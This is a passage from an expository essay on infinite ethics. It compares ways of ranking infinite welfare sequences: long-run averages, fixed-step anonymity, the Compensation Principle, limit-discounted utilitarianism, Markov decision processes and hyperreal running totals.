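We can define explicit rules if we give up linearity. For example, we can value each bounded sequence at the lowest level that its running average keeps approaching, which makes the block sequence worth 1/3. This rule, equivalent to one of Nakamura's examples, ranks every pair of bounded sequences and satisfies Finite Anonymity. No explicit rule can do both if it also satisfies Strong Pareto. However, the rule is not additive. Swapping the ones and zeros in the block sequence gives another sequence worth 1/3, but the two sequences add up to (1, 1, 1, ...), which is worth 1.

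### Two axiomatic defences of averaging

Nakamura derives the long-run average from five axioms, for bounded sequences that have one:

- *Uniform Pareto*: a sequence is better if every position has at least some fixed amount more.
- *Finite Anonymity*, as before.
- *Continuity*: if sequences that are all at least as good as v get closer and closer to u, then u is at least as good as v, and likewise with "at most". The distance between two sequences is the largest gap at any position.
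- *One-generation additivity*: adding the same amount to both sequences at one position does not change their ranking.
- *Mean consistency*: keep the first n entries of each sequence and replace all later entries with the average of those n. If u comes out at least as good as v in this way for every large n, then u is at least as good as v.

The first four axioms imply that (1, 1, 1, ...) is equally good when delayed to (0, 1, 1, ...). Finite Anonymity and one-generation additivity together imply that moving welfare from one position to another leaves a sequence equally good. If we move 0.005 from each of 201 later positions in (0, 1.01, 1.01, ...) to position 1, every position has at least 1.005, so Uniform Pareto ranks the sequence above (1, 1, 1, ...). The same argument works with any number above 1 in place of 1.01, as long as we draw on enough later positions. By Continuity, (0, 1, 1,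 ...) is then at least as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). It cannot be better, because it has no more welfare at any position, so the two are equally good.

Someone who thinks the delay is a loss can reject the step that uses Continuity. Overtaking and catching-up are consistent with the argument up to that step. They rank (0, 1 + ε, 1 + ε, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) for every positive ε, but rank (0, 1, 1, ...) below it. This is reasonable, because any positive gain, repeated forever, eventually makes up for the lost unit, and when ε is zero nothing does. Nakamura considers continuity and completeness appealing in themselves, and would rather weaken the Pareto principle than give them up. Lauwers (2014) is more sceptical in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, because whether a ranking is continuous depends on how we measure the distance between sequences. With a suitable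 measure, every ranking is continuous.

Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, do without continuity. They object that it adds requirements to the other axioms that nobody can identify exactly. Their approach starts from periodic sequences, which repeat a finite cycle forever, and uses seven axioms:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
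2. If one periodic sequence is better than another, enough repetitions of the better cycle can make up for any drawback in the rest of a longer cycle.
3. Rearranging the entries within a repeated cycle makes no difference.
4. If two cycles of equal length share their first entry, replacing it with another shared entry does not change their ranking.
5. No sequence has running averages that are unbounded.
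6. No sequence has a running average that fluctuates forever between two levels.
7. A sequence f is better than a sequence g exactly when there are periodic sequences x and y, with x better than y, that separate them. For every large n, repeating the first n entries of f must give something better than x, and repeating the first n entries of g must give something worse than y.

Li and Wakker state the fifth and sixth axioms in terms of preferences between periodic sequences, but these axioms amount to the conditions given here. A ranking meets all seven if and only if it orders sequences by their long-run average utility.

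The third axiom directly makes (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good, but it does not apply to (0, 1, 1, ...), which is not periodic. The seventh axiom makes this delay harmless. Suppose (1, 1, 1, ...) were better than (0, 1, 1, ...). Then some periodic sequence y, with an average below 1, would have to rank above the repeated first n entries of (0, 1, 1, ...), however large n is. But those entries average (n − 1)/n, which eventually exceeds the average of y. The axiom therefore rules out any preference based on a difference too small to affect the average. A reader who thinks that one lost unit matters even in an endless future has no reason to accept the axiom, and Li and Wakker prove that it does not follow from the other six.

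### Indifference to every finite loss

In both systems, no finite loss makes a difference, so the lost period doesn't either. Li and Wakker accept that any finite number of generations is negligible and that "only the long run matters". If the first million generations live at −1,000 and everyone after them at 1, the long-run average is 1, the same as if every generation had lived at 1. By this standard, a planner could starve the first generation for no benefit without making the future worse.

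Other shift-invariant rules have the same problem if they satisfy *full additivity*, under which adding the same sequence to both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking. By shift invariance,

(c, c, c, ...) ~ (0, c, c, ...).

Subtracting (0, c, c, ...) from both sides gives

(c, 0, 0, ...) ~ (0, 0, 0, ...).

Adding any sequence v to both sides shows that v is exactly as good as v with c added at position 1. Putting zeros before the first c gives the same result for any later position. Losses of welfare of any size, at any finite number of positions, therefore make no difference.

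The original argument for shift invariance does not support this result. Delaying Ann's life harms nobody, but taking away Ann's welfare harms Ann. In a world where everyone has welfare 1, both changes turn (1, 1, 1, ...) into (0, 1, 1, ...), so a rule that uses only the sequences must treat both changes the same way. A tie-breaker does not help. If we compare long-run averages first and use the running difference whenever the averages are equal, taking away Ann's welfare counts as a loss, but so does the delay.

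### Averages still depend on order

Long-run averages also conflict with the argument that a delay is harmless because it makes nobody's life worse. Inserting a neutral period after every good one turns (1, 1, 1, ...) into (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and lowers the long-run average from 1 to 1/2. Yet everyone still lives the same life, only later, so by that argument spreading out the entries should be harmless too.

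The difference is how far each entry moves relative to its position. According to Nakamura, Lauwers had earlier characterised the same linear averaging rules by their indifference to rearrangements in which the ratio of an entry's new position to its old one approaches 1 for later and later entries. A one-period delay adds an entry, so it is not a rearrangement, but it has a similar effect on positions. It moves entry n to position n + 1, so the ratio approaches 1, whereas spreading moves entry n to position 2n − 1, so the ratio approaches 2.

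If we fully accept the argument about lives, we need a rule that ignores order altogether. Lauwers illustrates the result with two sequences of ones and zeros. One repeats 99 ones and a single zero, and the other repeats a single one and 99 zeros. Their averages are 0.99 and 0.01. But each contains infinitely many ones and zeros, so we can rearrange either into the other, and a rule that ignores order must treat them as equally good.

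According to the forum post *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements*, if relabelling people never matters and everyone's welfare is bounded, an improvement is certain to survive only if all but finitely many people gain at least some fixed amount. Suppose infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have 2. Raising infinitely many people from 1 to 2 achieves nothing if infinitely many others stay at 1. One commenter took this as a good reason not to require that relabelling never matters.

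Li and Wakker acknowledge that their rule relies on order, and they restrict it to cases where a natural order exists, such as separate points in time or successive generations. An average is therefore unsuitable for someone who wants to ignore delays on the grounds that dates have no moral significance. It ignores small changes in timing but is sensitive to large ones.

### A narrower demand: fixed-step anonymity

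A more modest proposal requires only that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) be equally good. Each sequence endlessly repeats a pair of periods, one good and one neutral. Lauwers regards preferring the sequence that starts with 1 as a form of impatience, although Finite Anonymity already rules out impatience in Koopmans's sense, which concerns swapping two entries.

*Fixed-step anonymity* requires that any fixed-step rearrangement of a sequence be equally as good as the original. A rearrangement is fixed-step if, for some number k, it moves entries only within the first k positions, within the next k, and so on. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on is fixed-step with k = 2. This turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the principle implies that these two sequences are equally good.

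Fixed-step anonymity is compatible with Strong Pareto, because the *fixed-step catching-up criterion* satisfies both. This criterion ranks u at least as high as v if there is some k such that the running difference is never negative at positions k, 2k, 3k, .... The running difference between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its delay is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is zero at every even position, so the two are equally good. But the criterion ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above its delay, because the running difference is 1 everywhere. Fixed-step anonymity therefore does not imply that delays never matter.

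#### The conflict with Stationarity and Strong Pareto

As the opening section noted, even this narrower demand is inconsistent with the combination of Stationarity and Strong Pareto. Jonsson and Voorneveld credit several authors with this observation, including Dutta and, separately, Asheim and colleagues. The proof takes three steps:

1. Assume that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ~ (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
2. By Stationarity, putting a zero in front of both keeps them equally good, so (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ~ (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
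3. The sequence on the left in step 2 is the one on the right in step 1. By transitivity, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) ~ (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

The last two sequences differ only in position 1, where the first has 1 and the second has 0. Strong Pareto therefore ranks the first above the second, which contradicts step 3. The proof does not require the ranking to be complete or continuous, or to satisfy Finite Anonymity.

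The swaps themselves also show the conflict. If swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on is always neutral, Stationarity makes it neutral to swap positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The first set of swaps turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the second turns that into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Every 1 has moved two places to the right, so position 1 has fallen from 1 to 0 while every other position has the same value as at the start.

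*Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) examines which infinite rearrangements can be neutral without causing this problem. A rule can satisfy Strong Pareto and Stationarity and still be indifferent to swapping positions 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 9 and 10, and so on, with each pair starting at a square number. The pairs grow farther apart, so shifting the pattern and repeating the swaps cannot move entries along an endless chain. Among the rearrangements the paper builds from blocks, as in the fixed-step case, only those that leave infinitely many positions untouched can be neutral under such a rule. This rules out swapping every odd position with the next even one, which leaves no position untouched.

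Each of the familiar rules gives up one of the three requirements:

| Rule | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | Stationarity | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking and catching-up | First better | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-step catching-up | Equal | No | Yes |
| Long-run average | Equal | Yes | No |

Giving up Stationarity can, in practice, make a planner's preferences change over time. Under fixed-step catching-up, delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) makes no difference, but delaying (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is a loss, because the running difference is now 1 at every even position. Suppose a planner must choose between (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which both begin with a neutral period. Today the planner strictly prefers the first. Once the neutral period has passed, the choice is between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and a planner who applies the same rule afresh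 is indifferent, even though only the date has changed.

If we keep Stationarity and Strong Pareto, and the two sequences are comparable, the sequence that starts with 1 must be better. Overtaking and catching-up also rank it higher while giving every period equal weight, so this ranking does not require valuing early welfare more than late welfare.

### Two demands that a Paretian rule can meet

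Two weaker conditions keep part of the idea that delays should not matter and are consistent with Strong Pareto. One is Stationarity, which allows a delay to make a future worse but requires that delaying two futures together not change their ranking.

The other condition is that an improvement must remain an improvement if it is delayed. Dong-Xuan and Bich introduce this principle under the name *invariance with respect to delaying improving sequences*. If a project is worth carrying out now, it must still be worth carrying out a period later. Let d be the sequence of gains and losses that the project causes, and let 0 stand for a sequence of zeros. We can then write the condition as

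if d ≽ 0, then (0, d) ≽ 0.

The condition allows very different attitudes to time. Dong-Xuan and Bich use it to support a cautious form of discounting for a planner who is unsure which discount rate is correct. The planner calculates the value of a sequence at every rate, adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible rates, and takes the lowest result. A delay brings the discounted value closer to zero at each rate, so it cannot turn a worthwhile project into a harmful one. A broader version of the rule also includes Banach limits, under which a delay does not change the value.

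The Basu–Mitra, overtaking and catching-up criteria satisfy both conditions, and one calculation proves this for all three. For Stationarity, put the same entry c in front of u and v. The running difference between the new sequences is

0, D₁, D₂, D₃, ...,

which is the old running difference moved one place along. If the old one is at least zero from period T onward, the new one is at least zero from period T + 1 onward, and the converse also holds. This proves the result for overtaking. The lim inf is unchanged as well, so catching-up gives the same ranking as before. The Basu–Mitra criterion also requires u to do at least as well as v in every period from some point on, and this too simply starts a period later.

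For a delayed improvement, the running total of d replaces the running difference, and the delay again puts a zero in front of it. If a ranking satisfies full additivity, comparing u with v is the same as comparing u − v with 0. Stationarity then requires that d ≽ 0 if and only if (0, d) ≽ 0, and the condition on delayed improvements is one direction of this equivalence. Without full additivity, a ranking can satisfy one condition but not the other. The cautious form of discounting preserves improvements, but Dong-Xuan and Bich note that it can make a planner's choices inconsistent over time.

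Suppose a project lowers welfare by 1 in its first period and raises it by 1 in every later period, so that d = (−1, 1, 1, ...). Its running total is −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., so the project is worthwhile under overtaking and catching-up. If it starts a period late, the running total is 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., and the project is still worthwhile. But from period 2 onward, the total is always one unit lower than if the project had started on time.

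## Pricing a delay by average welfare

Delaying (1, 1, 1, ...) by one period of zero welfare leaves the running total one unit behind at every later date. Positive welfare in the inserted period could make up the shortfall. If u is the original sequence and c is the welfare in the inserted period, the delayed sequence is (c, u), and c is the compensation for the delay. Jonsson and Voorneveld propose that (c, u) is exactly as good as u when c equals the long-run average of u. On this proposal, that average is also the welfare we lose if the inserted period is neutral.

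### The Compensation Principle

Let ū stand for the long-run average of u. The *Compensation Principle* requires that

(ū, u) ~ u

for every bounded sequence u that has a long-run average.

For (1, 1, 1, ...), the average is 1, which is the price that Strong Pareto already implies.

The sequence u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has average welfare 1/2, so the principle makes (1/2, u) as good as u. Strong Pareto ranks (1/2, u) above (0, u), so u is better than (0, u), and inserting a neutral period at the start is a loss. The principle goes beyond overtaking and catching-up, which leave u and (c, u) unranked whenever c is strictly between 0 and 1.

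| u | Price of a one-period delay | Effect of inserting a neutral period |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | Loss of 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 1/2 | Loss of 1/2 |
| (2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ...) | 5/3 | Loss of 5/3 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | Loss of 1 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | None |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) | 0 | None |
| (−1, −1, −1, ...) | −1 | Gain of 1 |

Changing finitely many entries does not affect the price, so the 5 in the fourth row makes no difference. The Basu–Mitra, overtaking and catching-up criteria all leave the pair in the sixth row unranked.

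### Why the price is the average

Delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by two neutral periods lowers every running total by 1. If each one-period delay causes the same loss, that loss is 1/2.

Jonsson and Voorneveld turn this into a proof for any sequence u = (a, b, a, b, ...), assuming Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, Stationarity and full additivity.

1. Suppose that some compensation c makes up for the delay, so that (c, u) ~ u.
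2. By Stationarity, putting another c in front of both sequences keeps them equally good, so (c, c, u) ~ (c, u).
3. By transitivity, (c, c, u) ~ u. Written out, this is (c, c, a, b, a, b, ...) ~ (a, b, a, b, a, b, ...).
4. These sequences are identical from position 3 onward. Subtracting the second from both sides gives (c − a, c − b, 0, 0, ...) ~ (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).
5. By Finite Anonymity, (c − b, c − a, 0, 0, ...) is also as good as a sequence of zeros. By full additivity, so is the sum of the two, (2c − a − b, 2c − a − b, 0, 0, ...). Strong Pareto allows this only if 2c − a − b = 0, so c = (a + b)/2.

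For a longer cycle, we delay the sequence once for each period in the cycle, so that the later entries line up again.

Stationarity implies that the two delays cause equal losses. Under fixed-step catching-up, which violates Stationarity, the first delay causes no loss and the second causes a loss of one full unit. Someone who rejects Stationarity can therefore accept the total loss without accepting that each delay causes a loss of 1/2.

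The proof also assumes that some compensation exactly makes up for the delay. Catching-up satisfies all the proof's other conditions, yet under catching-up no value of c makes (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The proof therefore determines the right compensation only if one exists, and the Compensation Principle is the further assumption that one does.

#### How far the argument extends

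The same four conditions are enough for every sequence that eventually repeats a cycle. To cover more sequences, Jonsson and Voorneveld add a condition that compares u and v after all entries beyond the first n are replaced with zeros. If the truncated u is better than the truncated v for every large n, then u must be at least as good as v.

With this addition, the result covers every bounded sequence with a *regular average*, meaning that any long enough run of consecutive entries averages close to ū, wherever the run starts. All convergent sequences have this property. For the proof, suppose that c is less than ū but (c, u) is at least as good as u. By Stationarity, repeating the delay N times still gives a sequence at least as good as u. But at any late date, the N delays remove the last N entries of u from the running total and add N copies of c. For large N, the removed entries average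 about ū, so the original's total is ahead by about N(ū − c) at every late date. The condition about finite beginnings then implies that the original is better, which is a contradiction.

Some sequences have an average that is not regular. One example is a sequence of one 0 and one 1, then two 0s and two 1s, then three of each, and so on. Its long-run average is 1/2, but it contains runs of 0s and runs of 1s of every length. Under the Compensation Principle, the price of a delay is still 1/2, but the argument from repeated delays no longer supports that price.

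### Limit-discounted utilitarianism

Jonsson and Voorneveld's ranking rule, *limit-discounted utilitarianism*, starts by choosing a discount factor δ below 1. We multiply the difference between u and v in period n by δⁿ⁻¹ and add up the results. We then let δ approach 1 and see where the total goes:

u ≽ v if and only if lim inf (as δ → 1) of Σ δⁿ⁻¹(uₙ − vₙ) ≥ 0.

If the total approaches a finite number as δ approaches 1, that number is the *Abel sum* of the differences. The sum has to be taken before the limit, because setting δ equal to 1 at the start would give the ordinary infinite sum, which may not exist.

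For u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and the discounted total is

S = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ...

Multiplying S by δ gives δS = δ − δ² + δ³ − .... Adding this to S cancels every term except the 1, so S + δS = 1 and S = 1/(1 + δ). As δ approaches 1, S approaches 1/2.

| δ | Discounted total of u | Discounted total of v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
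| 0.9 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 50.251 | 49.749 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 500.250 | 499.750 | 0.500 |

As δ approaches 1, both totals grow without limit, but their difference approaches a finite value. If the inserted entry is c instead of 0, the difference is 1/(1 + δ) − c, which approaches 1/2 − c. The original sequence is better if c is below 1/2, worse if c is above 1/2, and equally good if c is 1/2.

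We can do the same calculation for any bounded sequence. Delaying a sequence by a neutral period multiplies its discounted total by δ, so the loss is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + ...).

The weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on add up to 1, so the loss is a weighted average of the welfare in u. For (1, 1, 1, ...), the loss is 1 at every discount factor. As δ approaches 1, the weights become more even, and the weighted average approaches the long-run average whenever the long-run average exists, as Georg Frobenius proved in 1880. Nakamura uses this fact to connect discounting with rules that rank sequences by their averages. Here the average measures the loss from a delay and does not rank the sequences themselves.

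Some ways of summing infinite series can fail to assign a value once an entry is inserted. Xu (2026), in *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?*, gives the example of Ramanujan summation, which in its strict form assigns a value to (0, 0, 0, ...) but none to (1, 0, 0, ...). Abel summation does not have this problem, because putting c in front of a sequence that has an Abel sum increases the sum by c. A neutral delay therefore leaves the Abel sum of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) at 1/2, in agreement with its price of 0. The sequence (1, 1, 1, ...) has no finite Abel sum, so the rule adds up differences between sequences rather than the sequences themselves.

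### Three conditions that determine the rule

Limit-discounted utilitarianism satisfies Strong Pareto, full additivity and the Compensation Principle. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that any transitive ranking of bounded sequences with these three properties agrees with limit-discounted utilitarianism on every pair u, v whose difference u − v has a finite sum or is eventually periodic. This includes every pair of eventually periodic sequences.

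The proof uses full additivity to show that u is at least as good as v exactly when s, the sequence of their running differences, is at least as good as (0, s), which is s delayed by one period (see the section on running totals). If s is bounded and has an average s̄, the Compensation Principle lets us replace s with (s̄, s). This leaves a comparison between (s̄, s) and (0, s), which differ only in their first entry. By Strong Pareto, u is therefore at least as good as v exactly when s̄ is at least zero. Frobenius's theorem shows that s̄ is also the Abel sum of u − v, so limit-discounted utilitarianism gives the same ranking. For the alternating pair, s is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and s̄ is 1/2.

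If the differences repeat a cycle whose average is not zero, s grows without limit and has no average. We can still compare the sequences by first making the better one slightly worse. For example, Askell's argument uses the worlds G = (2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ...) and B = (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, ...). Lowering G by 1 in every third period gives G′ = (2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, ...). For G′ and B, s is 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, ..., which averages 1, so G′ is better than B. G is better than G′ by Strong Pareto, and so better than B.

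The theorem does not assume Finite Anonymity, because the Compensation Principle already excludes ordinary discounting. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the compensation for delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is 0.526 instead of 0.5, since the good first period counts for more than the neutral one after it.

Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, shows that none of the three conditions is redundant. Catching-up violates only the Compensation Principle. Ranking by long-run averages violates only Strong Pareto. It satisfies the Compensation Principle because it makes (c, u) as good as u for *every* c. Jonsson constructs a third ranking that violates only additivity.

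### Why this is not impatience

In Koopmans's sense, a planner is impatient if swapping a larger benefit with a smaller, later one makes the future worse. Under limit-discounted utilitarianism, such a swap makes no difference. If the festival worth 5 is swapped with the ordinary period after it, the discounted difference is 4 − 4δ. This is 0.4 when δ is 0.9 and 0.004 when δ is 0.999, and it approaches zero as δ approaches 1. Delaying the whole sequence still makes it worse by 1, because the delay adds a neutral period.

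A commenter on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's work on decision processes, objected that discounting effectively ignores everything after some date. This is true of any fixed discount factor δ, but not of the limit as δ approaches 1. Suppose a project costs 1 in the first period and yields 0.01 in every later period. Its discounted value is −0.91 when δ is 0.9, −0.01 when δ is 0.99 and 8.99 when δ is 0.999. The value keeps growing as δ approaches 1, so the project is worthwhile. The post's writer at first agreed with the objection, but withdrew that agreement after a correction from Jonsson.

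The objection does apply to many rules that assign every sequence a number. Asheim and colleagues prove that any such rule that is continuous and satisfies both Strong Pareto and Stationarity makes the present a dictator, meaning the distant future can never overturn a strict ranking. Limit-discounted utilitarianism does not assign every sequence a number, so this result does not apply to it.

### Ties and unranked pairs

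Limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks u at least as high as v whenever the Basu–Mitra, overtaking or catching-up criterion does. It therefore never reverses their rankings, but it sometimes ties two sequences that overtaking or catching-up ranks strictly.

Limit-discounted utilitarianism agrees with catching-up, and disagrees with overtaking, that delaying (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) makes no difference. It disagrees with both about the sequence with a 1 only in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The original keeps regaining a lead of one unit over its delay, but its long-run average is 0, so limit-discounted utilitarianism treats the two as equally good. The discounted loss from the delay is about 0.009 when δ is 0.999 and approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Someone who thinks that an endless series of brief leads should count will prefer catching-up here, although the share of periods with a lead tends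 to 0.

The rule cannot set an exact price if the running average of a bounded sequence never settles. Discounting cannot completely smooth out the fluctuations in such a case. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, cite a theorem by Hardy and Littlewood that if the discounted averages of a bounded sequence settle as δ approaches 1, the running averages settle too, and at the same value.

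One of their examples uses factorials, k! = 1 × 2 × ... × k. In Jonsson and Voorneveld's version, welfare is 0 from period k! until just before period 2k!, for each k, and 1 at all other times. The zeros fill periods 1–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on. At the end of a long block of zeros, welfare has been 0 in about half of all periods so far, so the running average falls close to 1/2. It then climbs back towards 1 during the much longer block of ones that follows.

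The discounted average fluctuates less because its weights fall gradually instead of all stopping at the end of a block. The weight on the block of zeros that starts around period k! is approximately x − x², where x = δ^(k!). This is at most 1/4, reached when x = 1/2. The weight on all the other blocks of zeros becomes negligible, so the discounted average keeps moving between 3/4 and 1. The delay is therefore a loss if the compensation is 3/4 or less and a gain if it is 1 or more. For any amount in between, limit-discounted utilitarianism does not rank the two sequences.

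The width of this gap depends on how fast the blocks grow. For the earlier sequence of doubling blocks, the running average fluctuates between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted average eventually stays between about 0.497 and 0.503, so the value placed on a delay is almost exact.

Even when the price is inexact, we can often tell whether a neutral delay is a loss. In the factorial example, every possible price is at least 3/4, so the delay is a loss. But if we lower every entry by 0.9, the possible prices run from −0.15 to 0.1, and the rule does not determine whether a neutral delay makes the future better or worse.

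### Decision processes with finitely many states

In a *Markov decision process*, an agent observes the current state of a system in each period and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the reward for that period and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is *stationary* if the agent always chooses the same action in the same state. A policy and a starting state together produce a sequence of expected rewards, which the agent can compare with the sequences from other policies.

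In the example from the section on running totals, the agent chooses between (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). Catching-up does not rank these when c is between 0 and 2. The second sequence is the first delayed by one period, with c as compensation. Since the first sequence has an average of 1, the Compensation Principle implies that the agent should choose the first if c is less than 1, choose the second if c is more than 1, and be indifferent if c is exactly 1.

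Jonsson proves a similar result whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks every pair of sequences that stationary policies can produce, and any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, full additivity and the Compensation Principle agrees with it on all these pairs. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that an optimal policy always exists in this setting.

The result depends on how regular these sequences are. Suppose a machine yields 1 in each period when it is working and 0 when it is broken, and it has a one in four chance of changing state after each period. If it starts out working, the expected rewards are 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, and so on. This is a constant 1/2 plus the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which has a finite sum. Every stationary policy produces a repeating cycle plus a sequence with a finite sum. If two such sequences have the same average,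 their running difference is bounded and has an average, so we can apply the Compensation Principle to it.

Jonsson also derives the ranking without assuming the Compensation Principle. This derivation instead assumes Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, Stationarity, full additivity and the condition about finite beginnings, and requires the ranking to compare all the sequences that stationary policies produce. A continuity condition then settles the ties. This gives a reason to accept that some amount of welfare compensates for a delay, at least for these sequences, because an agent who accepts the other conditions must also accept this to rank every available policy.

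*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* suggests that these may be the only sequences we need to compare in practice, since a brain with finitely many neurons may have only finitely many possible states. But having finitely many states doesn't limit us to these sequences if policies can depend on the date. Xu shows that a system with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 1, can produce any sequence of expected rewards between 0 and 1 if the agent chooses the second action with the right probability in each period. These include the factorial sequence, which stationary policies can also produce when there are infinitely many states.

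The post's writer also worries that the rewards must stay fixed, although we may learn, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought. A commenter replies that existing models of decision processes allow the agent to learn the rewards. But such a model must represent the agent's beliefs, and there may be infinitely many possible states of belief. Jonsson's theorem also concerns only expected rewards, so it does not apply to a risk-averse agent.

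### What the price assumes about matching

Another commenter on the post objects that the order of the entries matters. The sequence (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) can be rearranged into (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...), which lowers the average, and therefore the loss assigned to a delay, from 1/2 to 1/3. The commenter accepts that order matters for moments in time, which have a natural order, but not for infinitely many people, who have none. The post's writer responds that allowing every rearrangement would require giving up the Pareto principle.

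Besides the order of the entries, the principle assumes that we compare the two worlds position by position. In step 4 of the proof, we compare the first a in (c, c, a, b, a, b, ...) with the second a in (a, b, a, b, ...). If we match by person instead, and the delay changes nobody's life, we compare each a and b with the same person's a or b in the other world, and these all cancel. Only the two inserted entries are left, and they make up for the delay only if 2c = 0, so c must be 0 whatever the average welfare is.

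We therefore cannot use the Compensation Principle to persuade someone who thinks that Ann, Ben and Cleo lose nothing by living a period later. For (1, 1, 1, ...), it adds nothing to Strong Pareto, which already implies that the delay is a loss if positions represent periods. The principle is more useful to someone who accepts that positions represent periods, because it determines how large the loss is and ranks pairs that the running totals leave unranked.

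The notation (c, u) also covers cases in which nothing is delayed. If Zoe lives in the period before Ann's with welfare 1/2, and everyone else lives at the same time as before, we can write the new world as (1/2, u). Whether we match by period or by person, Zoe's life is the only difference, so the new world is better if a life at 1/2 is worth adding, and the average welfare of the other lives is irrelevant. We can count a delay against the new world only if we know that the later entries have moved.

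Jonsson offers a reason to compare people by when they live, which would support matching by position. We can affect the welfare of future people only through their living conditions, and these change over time, so it is natural to ask how a policy affects whoever lives in a given year. Suppose one person is born in each period in both worlds, and conditions alternate between 1 and 0. If better conditions arrive a period late and the first person has 1/2, that person has half a unit less than their counterpart, the second has one unit more, the third one unit less, and so on. These are real differences in how people's lives go at each date, and under the principle the gains and losses balance.

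The argument is strongest when a shared past fixes the dates and the welfare itself comes later. For example, if a government can found a settlement that will produce (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), waiting a year loses half a unit of welfare. The wait is worthwhile only if the government can do something worth more than that in the meantime. The argument is less convincing if the delay moves people along with their living conditions and leaves the first period empty.

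## Giving a delay an infinite or infinitesimal cost

The Compensation Principle gives a value for the loss from a delay only if the sequence is bounded and has a long-run average. If (1, 2, 3, ...) is delayed by one period, the cumulative loss is 1 after one period, 2 after two and n after n, so no real number can express the total loss. The hyperreal numbers can express it because they include infinite numbers of many different sizes. They also include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

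### Numbers made from running totals

We can write any hyperreal number as an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers in square brackets. The ordinary number 3 is [3, 3, 3, ...], and [1, 2, 3, ...] is an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works place by place, so ω + ω = [2, 4, 6, ...] = 2ω and ω − 1 = [0, 1, 2, ...]. The number 1/ω = [1, 1/2, 1/3, ...] is infinitesimal.

Different sequences can stand for the same number, just as 1/2 and 2/4 do. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its sequence has greater entries at a large set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Under the definition in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), the set of all positions is large and the empty set is not. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that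 contains a large set. No further sets can be counted as large without breaking these rules, which means that for every set, either it or its complement is large. We also need the ultrafilter to be "free", which means that every set that omits only finitely many positions is large.

These rules leave many choices open. For example, either the odd positions or the even positions must be large, but not both, and the rules don't determine which. The number [1, 0, 1, 0, ...] equals 1 if the odd positions are large and 0 if the even positions are.

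The next step is to assign a hyperreal number to each welfare sequence. Bostrom first considers using the entries themselves. This fails because changing finitely many entries would not change the value, so (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) would have the same value. Bostrom therefore uses the running totals, which give (1, 1, 1, ...) the value [1, 2, 3, ...] = ω and (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) the value [1, 4, 5, 6, ...] = ω + 2. Moving the 3 one place later gives [1, 2, 5, 6, ...], which is still ω + 2. Delaying all of (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) by one place, with a 0 in front, gives [0, 1, 4, 5, ...] = ω + 1.

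Bostrom credits this idea to Ord, who had suggested it in 2004. Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, had meanwhile developed the same approach. Pivato's function assigns a hyperreal value to every sequence, even one that grows exponentially, and so ranks all of them without discounting. In a 2024 survey, Pivato and Fleurbaey list hyperreal criteria alongside overtaking and averaging criteria. Ord extends the idea to a general theory of infinite sums and integrals, in which an infinite sum runs up to position ω:

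u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + ... = [u₁, u₁ + u₂, u₁ + u₂ + u₃, ...].

### The cost of one inserted zero

A delay lowers the running total at position n by uₙ, so its cost is

[u₁, u₂, u₃, ...].

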